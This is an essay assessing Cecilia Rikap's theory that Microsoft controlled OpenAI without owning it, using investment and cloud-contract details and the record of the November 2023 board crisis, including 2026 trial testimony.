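# Cecilia Rikap on Microsoft's power over OpenAI and the November 2023 board crisis

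## Rikap's idea of control without ownership

Cecilia Rikap, an economist at University College London, argues that Microsoft has controlled OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, since 2019 without owning it. OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023, and he was back by 22 November. In Rikap's view, those five days "made explicit" what people in the tech industry already knew, that OpenAI was "a Microsoft satellite".

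Rikap made the claim in May 2024, at the start of *Dynamics of Corporate Governance Beyond Ownership in AI*, a report for the British think tank Common Wealth. In an article that year for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, Rikap extended the argument from investment to cloud computing, the renting of computers and software over the internet. The fullest statement of the theory is Rikap's book *The Rulers* (Verso, 2026), based on 112 interviews at large companies and on data about venture capital, acquisitions, open source, AI conferences and patents. Rikap is an associate professor at the university's Institute for Innovation and Public Purpose and was writing about digital monopolies before the OpenAI crisis, for example in the New Left Review essay *Capitalism as Usual?* (2023).

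### Who legally controlled OpenAI in 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit that aimed to develop advanced AI for the benefit of humanity. In March 2019 it set up a "capped-profit" company beneath the nonprofit, because it needed far more money than donors were likely to give. The company capped investors' returns, at a hundred times their investment for the first round, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board kept legal control of both. Its directors could hire and dismiss the chief executive, and they had to put the mission ahead of any investor.

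Microsoft made its first investment in OpenAI, of $1 billion, in July 2019. By November 2023 it was by far the largest investor, but it had no board seat and no vote in choosing directors. Rikap puts its stake at 49 per cent, but Microsoft said in December 2023 that it owned no portion of OpenAI and was only entitled to a share of profits. The difference matters less than it seems, because even a majority stake in the capped-profit company would not have given Microsoft control of the nonprofit's board.

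Rikap does not discuss this layer. The Common Wealth report describes the 2019 change as one "from a non-profit to a 'capped-profit' company" that came with Microsoft's investment, and omits the nonprofit that kept legal control. That is a gap in an account of corporate governance. If Microsoft controlled OpenAI, it did so even though the nonprofit's directors had every legal power to refuse it, so the claim has to be about what happened in practice.

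### Intellectual monopoly and intellectual rent

Rikap's explanation of how an investor without a vote could control a company starts from who holds knowledge. She takes the phrase "intellectual monopoly capitalism" from the Italian economist Ugo Pagano, who published an article on its crisis in 2014. In *Intellectual monopoly capitalism*, published by Social Europe, Rikap and the economist Cédric Durand argue that knowledge ought to be a public good, because one person's use of it leaves just as much for everyone else, but that leading companies have appropriated it as private capital.

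Rikap defines an intellectual monopoly as a company that keeps profiting by turning knowledge and data produced with many others into its own exclusive assets. Such a company need not be the only seller of anything. In *Freeing Europe from Cloud Giants* (2026), a Green European Journal interview about the book, Rikap counts IBM as an intellectual monopoly because of its research laboratory and Coca-Cola because of its brand.

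Intellectual rent is the extra profit that such a company earns from its exclusive hold on knowledge, data or code. Economists have long accepted that an innovator earns unusual profits until competitors copy the innovation or a newcomer overtakes it. Rikap argues that secrecy and intellectual property rights can extend that period almost indefinitely. A cloud software provider, for example, sells the use of the same code over and over, at almost no additional cost per customer, and the customers never see the code, so they cannot learn from it and build their own. She argues that the price they pay is mostly rent.

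Rikap's evidence that many organisations contribute to the knowledge is strongest for research. She told the Green European Journal that Amazon, Microsoft and Google produce around 90 per cent of their research with other organisations. Large tech companies have written thousands of papers with universities and other partners, but share only about a dozen patents with them. The contrast is striking, but it proves somewhat less than Rikap concludes from it. Anyone can read a published paper, and a patent that Microsoft holds alone may rest on work that Microsoft did alone. The figures do not show how much of the patents' value came from the partners.

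### From share classes to satellites

Rikap builds up to control beyond ownership through arrangements much older than the AI boom, starting inside the company with dual-class shares. Alphabet, Google's parent, has Class A shares with one vote each, Class B shares with ten votes and Class C shares with none. At the end of 2023 Google's founders held 86.5 per cent of the Class B shares. Class B made up only 6.99 per cent of all Alphabet shares, so the founders' holding was about 6 per cent of the stock but carried 51.5 per cent of the votes. Rikap cites figures from Jay Ritter, who collects data on stock market listings, showing that dual-class companies made up less than 15 per cent of tech listings until 2005 and have made up more than 40 per cent throughout the 2020s.

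This separates votes from money, but the founders' power still comes from a legal right attached to something they own. In franchising, the separation is between organisations. The owner of a franchised hotel is legally a separate business. The franchisor holds the brand, the business practices, the patented machinery and the registered designs, requires the hotel to use them all at prices it sets, and takes a share of the hotel's gross revenue.

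Global value chains, in which many firms in several countries each do one part of the production, work in a similar way, though the firms don't share a brand. Here Rikap follows Durand and William Milberg, who brought the idea of intellectual monopoly into the study of these chains. The leading firm may own few of the factories, but it has exclusive knowledge of how the parts fit together and who can do what. The other firms pay for their place in the chain through the rents it captures.

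The most detailed example of such control is Amazon's online marketplace for cloud services. Its sellers are formally independent, and Amazon calls them partners. According to the Common Wealth report, Amazon sets the rules for their prices, limits yearly increases, and takes one to three months to review each price change. Most of the sellers offer only computing services, and Rikap concludes that their turnover depends completely on the large tech companies.

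Control beyond ownership is the power to direct what another organisation does, and to take part of its gains, without owning most of it. A satellite is a legally independent company controlled in this way, whose work and growth depend on a larger firm and benefit that firm. Rikap uses "satellite" freely but never formally defines it. She also does not say how much direction, or how large a share of the gains, is enough to count as control.

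Both conditions are needed to distinguish the control Rikap describes, which lasts and extends to decisions that no contract spells out, from other advantages that big companies have. A firm with ordinary market power can charge high prices, but its customers still decide what to do with what they buy. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, is close to this. Rikap calls it an intellectual monopoly with a "chokepoint", meaning control over one specific market, but does not count it among the rulers of her title. Those are Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which she says combine several chokepoints with a "panopticon", the ability to monitor the information that moves through a whole network and use it to plan. Majority ownership gives a company legal control, such as Google gained over the AI laboratory DeepMind when it bought it in 2014. Bargaining strength can be large but temporary. A supplier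 may extract harsh terms during a shortage and have no say in the customer's plans a year later.

Rikap argues that a company's control lasts because of its position in a network. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman described in 2019 how states exploit the hubs of global networks to coerce other states, and called this "weaponized interdependence". Rikap applies the idea to the companies that run the hubs. She sees a small, stable core of leading firms surrounded by a "turbulent periphery" of smaller ones that compete with each other. For example, Microsoft sells several developers' AI models on its cloud, and Rikap argues that competition between the developers pushes each one to specialise and keeps it from growing into a rival of Microsoft.

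### Dependence without direction

Netflix is a hard case for the definition. Rikap uses it to explain the cloud, since even a company of that size rents much of the software behind its service. Netflix runs on Amazon's cloud, although Amazon competes with it in streaming. It depends on Amazon, pays it rents and would struggle to leave quickly. But Amazon does not choose Netflix's programmes, set its subscription prices or decide which countries it enters. By the definition above, Netflix is a dependent company but not a satellite, because Amazon does not direct it.

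Rikap may not accept this. In the article for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, she writes of control through the cloud "over any organization, be they funded or not by big tech", which would include Netflix. Elsewhere she allows that the degree of control varies. In the Common Wealth report, she notes that large customers can gain bargaining power by spreading their work over several clouds, although this costs enough to cancel the savings of moving to the cloud. For start-ups, she writes, "there is no way out".

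Meta also complicates Rikap's idea. When she wrote, it had no cloud of its own to rent out, so customers ran its Llama models on the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which Rikap treats as dependence. She also explains that Meta gave Llama away partly to take users from rivals, above all ChatGPT, in whose success Microsoft had a large interest. Meta was therefore acting against the interests of Microsoft, whose cloud it needed. Microsoft could evidently collect rent for the computing without controlling Meta's strategy, though control beyond ownership involves both.

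Rikap offers no test for showing that a company is not a satellite, but her conditions suggest what evidence would count. The best evidence would be that the company made a decision the larger firm cared about, such as what to build next or whom to sell to, against that firm's wishes and was able to stick to it. It would also count if the company moved much of its computing to one of the larger firm's competitors at a cost it could afford, or if most of its profits and technical knowledge went to parties other than the larger firm. The larger firm's lack of a board seat counts for little, since Rikap argues that control doesn't require one.

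A company that left Microsoft's cloud for Amazon's or Google's would no longer be Microsoft's satellite, but it would still be renting from one of the three firms that Rikap calls rulers. The move would refute her 2024 claim about Microsoft but barely weaken the thesis of *The Rulers*, which concerns all three companies together.

### How reviewers have received the theory

Reviewers have mostly welcomed the book. Tim Christiaens, in *Big Tech and the rise of intellectual monopolies* for the LSE Review of Books, thinks it fills a gap because other authors have described how tech companies dominate workers, consumers and governments, while Rikap describes how they dominate other businesses. Christiaens contrasts older monopolists, which tried to own their whole supply chains, with companies that coordinate "subordinate yet nominally independent organisations". Penguin Random House's publicity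 page for *The Rulers* quotes Alex Shephard of The New Republic, who found the book persuasive about the limits of anti-monopoly tactics, and Ben Tarnoff of The New York Review of Books, who called it the most comprehensive picture yet of how these companies gain and use power. The publisher chose these quotes to sell the book, so they don't show what doubts the reviewers had.

The more serious problem is that the theory may apply to too many cases. Jacobin's *The Cloud Cartel Has Created a Global Rentier Economy*, an admiring review, quotes Rikap's statement that the three companies are "capable of controlling nearly every organization and nation reliant on AI" and calls it a bold claim. But if nearly everyone who uses the cloud is under control, saying that OpenAI was too tells us little about OpenAI. Some of Rikap's data raise the same problem. She counted the AI companies that had raised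 money between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and February 2024, and found Google among the leading investors in 136 of them and Microsoft in 50. She infers that the tech giants are "controlling most of the AI start-ups' universe" because at least one of them appears in almost every cluster of investors. But her map of investors leaves out the amounts invested, as she acknowledges, and an investor can be among a start-up's top five and have no influence on what it does.

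The editor of Critical Takes' *Newsletter No 26* (2026), who admires the book, points out that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, relies heavily on Amazon, Google and Microsoft for computing and for selling its products, and that all three are also its commercial rivals. The editor adds that AI is now threatening Google's profits from search advertising, and concludes that the picture is "big and complicated".

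Rikap's work provides a reply. In Critical Takes' *Knowledge predators* (2026), the same editor explains that large companies accept being locked into a cloud because the technology helps them extract more value from their own industries. They can be subordinate to Microsoft while dominating everyone else they deal with. The control Rikap describes also doesn't require anyone to dictate each decision. A cloud company limits its customers' choices by deciding which tools to offer, at what price and on what terms.

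I find this convincing as an account of dependence. But it weakens the claim about OpenAI, because a company can choose freely within limits someone else has set, and a board that dismisses its chief executive may be doing exactly that. Calling OpenAI a satellite in the stronger sense requires showing that Microsoft could steer particular decisions, and how.

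## How investment and Azure gave Microsoft leverage

Microsoft invested in OpenAI in three stages: $1 billion in 2019, $2 billion more by 2021, and another $10 billion under a January 2023 deal, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Rikap gives the same amounts, which total $13 billion. According to Windows Central's *Microsoft obscures OpenAI's $11.5 billion loss last quarter*, Microsoft reported that it had committed this total and had paid $11.6 billion of it by the end of September 2025.

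So more than two and a half years after the third deal, Microsoft still had not paid all the money. Rikap does not emphasize this, but paying in stages is itself a source of leverage. Beyond its contractual rights, an investor that still owes a large sum can delay payment or argue about conditions, and a company that spends money quickly has to keep that investor willing to pay. News reports during the board crisis said that OpenAI had received only a fraction of the $10 billion, and that much of it took the form of computing on Azure, Microsoft's cloud.

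### Cloud credits and the "double dip"

A cloud credit is prepaid computing on one provider's cloud. In the article for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, Rikap describes credits as venture capital "targeted to specific uses". A start-up can spend cash with any supplier, but it can spend Azure credits only on Azure. Its engineers then write their software for Azure, which makes leaving more expensive.

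Rikap also argues that credits cost the cloud companies very little, since small projects use a tiny part of their capacity. That may be true of credits for a university laboratory, but OpenAI needed supercomputers that Microsoft had to build for it. Credits on that scale were expensive for Microsoft, and they gave it influence by tying OpenAI to Azure.

In the Common Wealth report, Rikap says that cloud companies and the chip designer Nvidia can "double dip" when they invest in start-ups. They get money back when the start-up buys computing from them, and they keep their stake. Suppose, for illustration, that a cloud company invests $100 million in a start-up, $60 million of it in credits and $40 million in cash. The start-up uses all the credits and spends $20 million of the cash on the same cloud. If the computing costs the investor half its list price, the investor spends $40 million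 providing it. Adding the $20 million in cash that did not come back, the investor has paid $60 million for a stake nominally priced at $100 million. It has also gained a customer whose software runs on its cloud.

The discount depends on the investor having spare capacity. If other customers would have paid full price for the same machines, the investor has given up $80 million in sales, and the stake has cost it the full $100 million. Cloud companies have been short of AI chips for much of the time since 2023, so Microsoft's saving may have been small.

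CentrumXP, a Polish technology site, reported from Microsoft's annual filing that Microsoft took $24.1 billion in revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, nearly twice everything it had promised to invest. That includes payments for Azure services and a share of OpenAI's revenue. It is not all profit, because Microsoft has to pay for the data centres out of it. Microsoft was also a large creditor, since OpenAI still owed it $6 billion at the end of the year.

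Microsoft's gains from its stake have been mostly on paper. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told investors in October 2025 that Microsoft had "roughly 10Xed" its investment. But OpenAI was losing money, and Microsoft recorded $2.7 billion of net losses from OpenAI for the nine months to March 2025. It recorded a net gain of $5.9 billion for the same months a year later, mainly because OpenAI's restructuring raised the stake's book value. Rikap mentions only a share of profits, but Microsoft's share of revenue has been worth more so far because OpenAI has to pay it whether or not it makes a profit. This strengthens her point about the double dip.

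### Azure and the limits on selling elsewhere

OpenAI agreed in 2019 to train and run its models on Azure alone. Rikap argues that OpenAI could not have done this work in-house, because no one outside the big tech companies had enough advanced processors or enough people who knew how to connect them. She notes that 276 OpenAI employees wrote the report introducing GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, and included a special acknowledgement to Microsoft. Microsoft used what it learned from meeting OpenAI's needs to improve Azure's systems for training AI, and it now sells a standard version of those systems to other customers. In Rikap's terms, Microsoft turned knowledge the two companies had produced together into its own asset.

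The contract also barred OpenAI from selling its models through Amazon's or Google's cloud, while Microsoft was free to offer Meta's Llama models on Azure beside OpenAI's. Rikap calls this "further proof of power asymmetries". The restriction is the best evidence she has that Microsoft directed OpenAI, because choosing where to sell is one of the main decisions a company makes. Many large businesses keep their data on Amazon's cloud, and OpenAI could not sell to them there.

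Microsoft could also reach customers that did not want to deal with it. Rikap's example is Salesforce, a business software company that competes with Microsoft and might hesitate to buy AI from it. Salesforce could buy from OpenAI instead, and Microsoft would still earn money because OpenAI's service ran on Azure.

Still, exclusive contracts are common. OpenAI signed this one in return for money and computing that it could hardly have found elsewhere in 2019. A contractual ban on selling through other clouds doesn't by itself show the control Rikap describes, which is supposed to extend to decisions that no contract spells out.

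### Early access, and whether Microsoft steered the research

Rikap says that Microsoft had the technology behind ChatGPT months before the public did and built it into its own software ahead of rivals. The record supports her on early access. Microsoft's search engine, Bing, was already running on GPT-4 in February 2023, five weeks before OpenAI announced the model. The October 2025 contract included rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, a category that included models meant only for research or internal use. Microsoft thus knew more about what OpenAI was working on than most investors know about a company's work.

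Her claim about research direction is much weaker. She writes that OpenAI released ChatGPT after "a push from Microsoft to halt the development of more advanced LLMs" (large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots) and to build an application on a model it already had. If true, this would be the clearest case of Microsoft directing OpenAI's work. But Rikap gives no source for the claim, and the dates don't fit it well. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT came out, and spent the following months testing it. Microsoft may well have pressed for a product, as most investors would, but if it also asked OpenAI to stop work on better models, any pause was short.

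Elsewhere in the report, Rikap says only that the 2019 investment gave Microsoft "a chance to steer" OpenAI's work. That is plausible for an investor that also supplied all the computing, but it doesn't mean Microsoft did steer the work.

### What the 49 per cent referred to

Rikap's statement that Microsoft "owns 49 per cent of OpenAI" goes back to January 2023 news reports about the $10 billion deal. According to those reports, Microsoft would receive 75 per cent of the profits of OpenAI's for-profit arm until it had recovered its investment, and would then hold a 49 per cent stake in that arm. Microsoft did not publish the terms. OpenAI's parent nonprofit had no shares, so nobody could own part of it.

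*The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership* (Microsoft, 2025) puts Microsoft's stake in OpenAI's for-profit at 32.5 per cent before OpenAI's recent funding rounds and roughly 27 per cent after them. Both figures treat all rights to shares as already converted. They do not show that the 49 per cent was wrong in 2023, because that figure was a share of capped profits rather than of the company's stock, but for the same reason "owns" is the wrong word for the earlier arrangement.

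Microsoft's accounts are better evidence about control than the size of its stake in OpenAI. Microsoft records the investment by the equity method, which US companies generally use when they have significant influence over a business but do not control it. The rule is looser for limited liability companies like OpenAI's old for-profit arm. But Microsoft kept the method after October 2025, when the arm became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside profit. So for accounting purposes Microsoft claims influence but not control. Accountants look mainly at legal rights, though, and Rikap argues that Microsoft's power over OpenAI goes beyond those rights.

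### What Rikap's count of investments measures

In Rikap's count of AI start-ups, Google was among the leading investors in 136, Microsoft in 50 and Amazon in 39. The data come from Crunchbase, a database of start-ups and their investors.

The rest of the ranking suggests that these numbers are a poor measure of control. Techstars and Y Combinator, which give many young companies small sums and advice, come first with 253 and 207. Innovate UK, the British government's innovation agency, ranks ahead of Microsoft with 59, but it clearly doesn't control more of the AI industry. Microsoft's total also counts its $10 billion deal with OpenAI once, the same as a small investment in a little-known company.

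Rikap's map of investors has a similar limit. It shows the 150 investors that most often appear together and links those that fund the same companies. A link between Google and a venture capital fund therefore means only that they funded some of the same start-ups.

The amounts invested are better evidence. According to Rikap, Google, Microsoft and Amazon provided two-thirds of the $27 billion that AI start-ups raised in 2023, or about $18 billion. If that includes Microsoft's $10 billion for OpenAI, one deal makes up more than half of the three companies' total. Funding for AI start-ups would then be concentrated in a few very large deals rather than spread across hundreds of companies. Judging an investor's power requires knowing how much of a start-up's money it provides, whether it also supplies the computing, and what the contract forbids. Microsoft had a lot of power over OpenAI in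 2023 by all three measures, but probably not over most of the other 49 companies on its list.

### How the contract changed from 2024 to 2026

Microsoft began to lose its position as OpenAI's exclusive computing supplier soon after Rikap's report came out. In June 2024 OpenAI arranged to use computing from Oracle, a smaller cloud company, with Microsoft's cooperation. In January 2025, when OpenAI announced the Stargate data centre project with Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank, Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply new computing. It kept a right of first refusal, so OpenAI had to offer Microsoft the chance to supply any new capacity before turning to another company.

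Larger changes came on 28 October 2025, when OpenAI restructured its for-profit arm, and on 27 April 2026. OpenAI also published the October terms, and Microsoft (2026) set out the April terms in *The next phase of the Microsoft-OpenAI partnership*. In the table, AGI means artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most valuable work better than people. The API is the connection through which other companies' software uses OpenAI's models.

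| | Before 2025 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where OpenAI gets its computing | Azure, with Microsoft's agreement needed for exceptions | Any provider, but OpenAI must buy a further $250 billion of Azure services | Microsoft remains the "primary cloud partner" |
| Where OpenAI can sell | API only on Azure | API still only on Azure, other products on any cloud | All products on any cloud, normally on Azure first |
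| Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models | Exclusive | Exclusive until AGI, and continuing through 2032 | Non-exclusive, through 2032 |
| OpenAI's revenue share payments | Yes | Until an expert panel confirms AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |

The October agreement also ended Microsoft's right of first refusal. Days later OpenAI signed a seven-year, $38 billion contract for computing from Amazon. In February 2026 Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, and Microsoft and OpenAI responded with a joint statement that the terms between them had not changed and that the API would stay on Azure. They amended those terms in April, and according to CentrumXP the amendment allowed OpenAI to work with Amazon's cloud. Until then, Amazon could offer only the models that OpenAI had released for anyone to download. Neither company appears to have announced a further change by early December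 2026.

OpenAI needed Microsoft's agreement to restructure, and Microsoft gained a good deal in return. Until October 2025, OpenAI could declare on its own that it had reached AGI, which would have ended important Microsoft rights. Since then, an outside panel has had to confirm any such declaration, and under the April terms the revenue share no longer depends on technical progress. Microsoft also stopped paying OpenAI a share of its own revenue. Some of the old terms had restricted Microsoft too. The October agreement allowed it to pursue AGI independently, which suggests that it had previously promised OpenAI not to.

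### Has the satellite left?

These changes could mean that OpenAI is no longer a Microsoft satellite, if it ever was. It can buy computing from Amazon, Microsoft's largest cloud competitor, sell its models there and take Amazon's money. Microsoft's contract had restricted these decisions most clearly. If Microsoft could direct OpenAI, it presumably would not have allowed any of them. Microsoft agreed to the changes and received something in return, so they don't prove that OpenAI can defy it, but they do show that OpenAI bargained successfully over things Microsoft cared about.

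The other reading is that OpenAI's dependence has spread to more companies. Amazon now invests in OpenAI and sells it computing, so like Microsoft it can profit both as an investor and as a supplier. This reading fits *The Rulers*, in which Rikap treats Amazon, Microsoft and Google as a group. She does not seem to have commented publicly on the 2025 and 2026 contracts, so applying the book to them is an inference from her theory.

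Oracle fits this second reading less well. News reports in September 2025 valued its contract with OpenAI at $300 billion, more than OpenAI's new commitment to Azure, and Oracle is not one of Rikap's three rulers. She might reply that Oracle is close to Microsoft. In the article for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, she cites a 2023 agreement for Oracle to run its cloud services inside Microsoft's data centres as an example of leading companies working together. But if every large supplier belongs to the same group, we can no longer use the theory to identify which company is in charge.

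The first reading seems right about Microsoft, at least since April 2026. Microsoft's gains from OpenAI have grown enormously, but its contractual power to direct the company has shrunk, and the gains alone don't make OpenAI a satellite of Microsoft. The second reading is right that OpenAI still cannot operate without a few very large suppliers. It is therefore dependent in the way Netflix is, but on a far larger scale, and some of its suppliers also own shares in it.

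Microsoft has come to depend on OpenAI. Directions on Microsoft (2025), a firm that analyses the company for its customers, reported that OpenAI's commitments made up a substantial part of a 112 per cent rise in Microsoft's commercial bookings, even before the $250 billion agreement. As late as March 2026, no single customer accounted for more than a tenth of Microsoft's sales. Bishop (2026) reports in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* that OpenAI brought in $10 billion in the quarter to September, about 11 per cent of Microsoft's revenue and more than Windows licences and Surface devices combined. Corden (2026), in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*, puts OpenAI's share of Microsoft's AI revenue at around 70 per cent. Microsoft would find it hard to cut off a customer of that size, even one that owed it $6 billion.

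## Whether the November 2023 crisis shows that Microsoft held power

When OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman, they used their legal power in a way that Microsoft plainly disliked, so the crisis is a better test of Rikap's claim than the contracts are. The record of it is now unusually full. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which reviews mergers, investigated whether Microsoft had gained control of OpenAI. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, sued OpenAI, Altman and Microsoft, and the trial in spring 2026 made public many of the texts and much testimony.

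### Five days in November 2023

At the start of November 2023, the board had six members. Three were executives: Altman, the president Greg Brockman and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The three outsiders were Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora. Sutskever and the outsiders voted 4–0 to dismiss Altman, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026).

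At noon Pacific time on Friday 17 November, the board told Altman that he was fired and immediately published the news. It also removed Brockman from the board, and he resigned from the company hours later. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site that reviewed more than 200 court documents, reports that Microsoft heard 10 to 15 minutes before Altman did. Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, whom the board had chosen as interim chief executive, had called Microsoft to tell them.

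By Saturday evening Microsoft's lawyers had prepared a new subsidiary that could employ Altman and his colleagues. On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Shortly before midnight Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman would lead a new AI lab at Microsoft. On Monday 20 November a large majority of OpenAI's staff signed a letter threatening to move there unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. On Tuesday morning Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, publicly confirmed that the company would hire any of them who wanted to come. At 10.03 that night, already 22 November in New York and London, OpenAI announced that Altman would return.

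Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a software executive, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined. The changes took effect on 29 November. Altman did not get his board seat back until March 2024, and he had to accept an investigation into the events behind his firing.

In December 2023 Microsoft gained the right to send a non-voting observer to OpenAI's board meetings, which it gave up in July 2024. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) counts this among the signs that Microsoft's influence had limits, but the regulator was investigating Microsoft at the time, so the company had good reason to look uninvolved. A more revealing footnote in the same decision states that Microsoft could have appointed a director to the nonprofit's board under the 2019 and 2021 contracts but never did. The 2023 contract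 no longer included that right, so Microsoft had no seat in November 2023 partly because it had not taken one earlier.

### Rikap's three sentences

Rikap covers the crisis in three sentences at the start of the Common Wealth report. Apart from the dates and the claim that OpenAI had been a satellite since 2019, she says only that Microsoft "offered shelter to Altman and those wanting to leave the company with him". She later adds that Microsoft had avoided regulators' attention by investing in OpenAI without buying it, at least until "the attempt to fire Altman". The board did fire him, so calling it an "attempt" gives more weight to the reversal than to the firing. She does not discuss the board's reasons, the staff letter or the change of directors.

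She was introducing a report whose main evidence lies elsewhere, and it would be unfair to read three sentences as a proof. The following argument is a reconstruction of what they seem to assume:

1. OpenAI's board had the legal power to dismiss Altman.
2. The board reversed its decision within five days.
3. Microsoft's offer to hire Altman and his staff made the reversal possible.
4. Whoever can force a board to reverse such a decision holds effective power over the company.
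5. So Microsoft held effective power over OpenAI, and had held it since 2019.

The steps do not quite join up. Making a reversal possible is less than forcing it, and nothing before the conclusion mentions 2019.

### Why the board gave in

The board's power to dismiss Altman is undisputed, but the way it did so is difficult for Rikap to explain. The directors did not consult Microsoft, and the CMA found that their decision had nothing to do with Microsoft. Toner testified that their grounds included a lack of "honesty and candor" and "resistance to board oversight", as Local News Matters (2026) reported. She also complained that Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without approval from the companies' joint safety board, but the case against Altman was about whether the directors could believe him. If OpenAI were a satellite in Rikap's strong sense, it would be unlikely to remove the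 chief executive Microsoft relied on and give Microsoft only a few minutes' warning.

But the board could not sustain its decision to fire Sam Altman. That failure makes Rikap's reading persuasive, though it is hard to tell how much of the pressure on the board came from Microsoft.

Much of it came from OpenAI's own employees, and it began before Microsoft had offered them anything. Scott wrote to colleagues that weekend that a "whole horde" of them had contacted Altman and Brockman, "saying they will resign". The CMA found that OpenAI's staff and executives, not Microsoft, organised the letter. They also sought Microsoft's support. Murati texted Scott early on Monday that they were "close to having the board resign", and later that morning she urged Nadella to publicly state his support, according to AIChief's *Mira Murati’s deposition*. Sutskever signed the letter too, although he had prepared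 the report accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". He told the court that he changed sides, in what he called "a Hail Mary", because he feared the turmoil would destroy OpenAI.

The staff also had money at stake. News reports at the time described a pending share sale, led by the investment firm Thrive Capital, that would let employees sell at a valuation of about $86 billion. The firing put the sale in doubt, and Thrive and other investors pressed for Altman's return for their own reasons. These pressures did not depend on Microsoft. But employees who resigned risked losing their unvested shares, which would normally make a threat of mass resignation hard to believe. Nadella confirmed in a deposition that Microsoft had estimated that hiring the whole team would cost roughly $25 billion, enough to match their pay and unvested equity, which few employers could have considered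 paying.

The board made things worse for itself by saying only that Altman had not been "consistently candid". Its members later gave fuller reasons under oath, but the staff did not hear them in time. McCauley described "repeated crisis events" and a "toxic culture" of dishonesty that others were copying, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). She said the directors were hearing that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to tell them, "There's been an evil coup." One director also said that Murati's conversations with the board had been a significant factor in the firing, and that Murati seemed "totally uninterested" in telling her team so. A fuller statement might not have saved the board, since many employees were loyal to Altman and had a financial stake in his leadership, but it would have given them something to weigh against his account.

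Rosie Campbell's testimony complicates the idea that Microsoft lured the staff away. Campbell worked on AI safety at OpenAI and signed the letter. According to SarkariForms, she told the jury she did so because she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety. Microsoft's offer still gave her a reason to sign, but only because she saw it as a threat to OpenAI that reinstating Altman would avert.

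The CMA concluded that Altman "may not have been reinstated" without Microsoft's active support, but that Microsoft did not act alone. That seems about right. Without Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's staff, the board might have held out longer and perhaps won. But if the staff had been content with the firing, Microsoft would have hired Altman, Brockman and a few loyal researchers, and the board's decision would have stood.

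### Offering a way out and giving orders

The reconstructed argument treats "effective power" as one thing, but it could mean the power to block a decision, to offer people a way out, or to direct the company. Microsoft's position looks very different depending on which is meant.

Microsoft could block some decisions, but it had no say in choosing the chief executive. An OpenAI memo of June 2019, which GeekWire found among the exhibits, lists "Major Decisions" that needed the approval of investors who had supplied a majority of the money invested. These included mergers, dissolution and changes of structure. Microsoft had supplied 85 per cent of the money, so it had an effective veto over them.

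In November 2023, Microsoft could offer OpenAI's staff a way out. Such an offer can be devastating, but it works only when many people already want to leave, and it is expensive. Nadella was also defending an investment that Microsoft could easily have lost. He said that hiring the team "was definitely not my preferred thing" and that the worst outcome would have been for them to join a competitor. Courthouse News reports that he wanted to keep Altman and Brockman from starting a new company or going to Google or Musk's xAI.

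The negotiations over the new board are the best evidence on whether Microsoft could also direct OpenAI. On 21 November Altman discussed candidates by text with Nadella, Scott and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. Scott answered one name with "Strong strong no". GeekWire called this "something closer to a shadow veto". The name was Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, according to an unredacted version of the messages described in GeekWire's *Strong, strong no*. Nadella testified that he had objected to her and to Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. Scott had suggested Gordon, however, so Nadella was objecting to a candidate proposed by Microsoft.

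Microsoft had less success in getting people chosen. It put forward 13 or 14 candidates and none of them joined the board at first, according to The American Bazaar, although Sue Desmond-Hellmann, whom Nadella had suggested, became a director later. Smith thought Summers was "so mercurial" that he was too risky. Altman replied that he would accept Summers and asked, "can you guys live with it?" Summers got the seat. Nadella testified that Altman and other insiders had started these discussions and that the board could have ignored him. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but the outcome partly supports him, because Microsoft could not pick the board. Altman did want Microsoft's consent, however, and may have deferred to it on the candidate it most disliked. In the texts, executives of a commercial partner screened a charity's directors partly by whether they had ties to Microsoft's rivals,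 which is more influence than "no board seat" suggests.

Microsoft was nevertheless pleased with the outcome. On 20 November Nadella promised changes to OpenAI's governance, and the headline of *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing* (Jones, 2023) quotes him as saying, "Surprises are bad". Two days later Meyer (2023) published *The OpenAI outcome is pretty ideal for Microsoft*. But benefiting from a result is poor evidence of having caused it, and the formal change Microsoft obtained was an observer seat on OpenAI's board, which it kept for about seven months.

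Nadella was describing Microsoft's ability to survive the loss of OpenAI when he made a remark during the crisis that sounds like an admission of control. He told the journalist Kara Swisher that Microsoft was not "hands off" and added, "we are below them, above them and around them". When Musk's lawyer put this to him at the trial, Nadella answered that he had been talking about the technology. The American Bazaar reports his explanation that he wanted customers to know "that they can count on us". This is believable, because in the same interview with Swisher he stressed that Microsoft had all the intellectual property rights it needed to carry on. Being able to carry on without OpenAI strengthened Microsoft's bargaining position, but it didn't mean that Microsoft ran OpenAI.

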